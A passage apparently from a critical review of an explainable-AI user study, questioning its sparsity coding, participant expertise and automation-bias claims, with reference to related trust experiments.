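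The paper also reports a negative association between sparsity and confidence, and presents this as evidence against concentrated lists. That interpretation depends on how the analysis coded sparsity. A lower L1/L2 ratio means a more concentrated list, so if the analysis used the raw ratio, concentrated lists went with higher confidence. The safer conclusion is that the study doesn't support the idea that a high top-k share makes an explanation clearer.

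Only five of the study's 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most participants said they knew little about the subject of each dataset. The sessions were too short to show whether people learn to use explanations better over time. Every chart had four features, so the study compares a short list with no list, but not with a longer one.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes the rise in confidence as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The results are consistent with automation bias but don't establish it. Reviewers rated their confidence in their own decisions, not their trust in the model, and some may have been too hesitant to begin with. Comparing how often they accepted a wrong score with and without an explanation would be a more direct measure.

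Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closer to that measure, and found that people who could see a model's workings corrected fewer of its large mistakes. But those people didn't follow the model more closely when pricing ordinary apartments. Kulesza and colleagues found that a crude explanation could reduce trust, so giving reasons doesn't always increase it. The participants in these experiments were reviewing cases, estimating prices or listening to music. None had been refused a loan, so the experiments don't show whether a letter giving four reasons makes an applicant more willing to accept a refusal.
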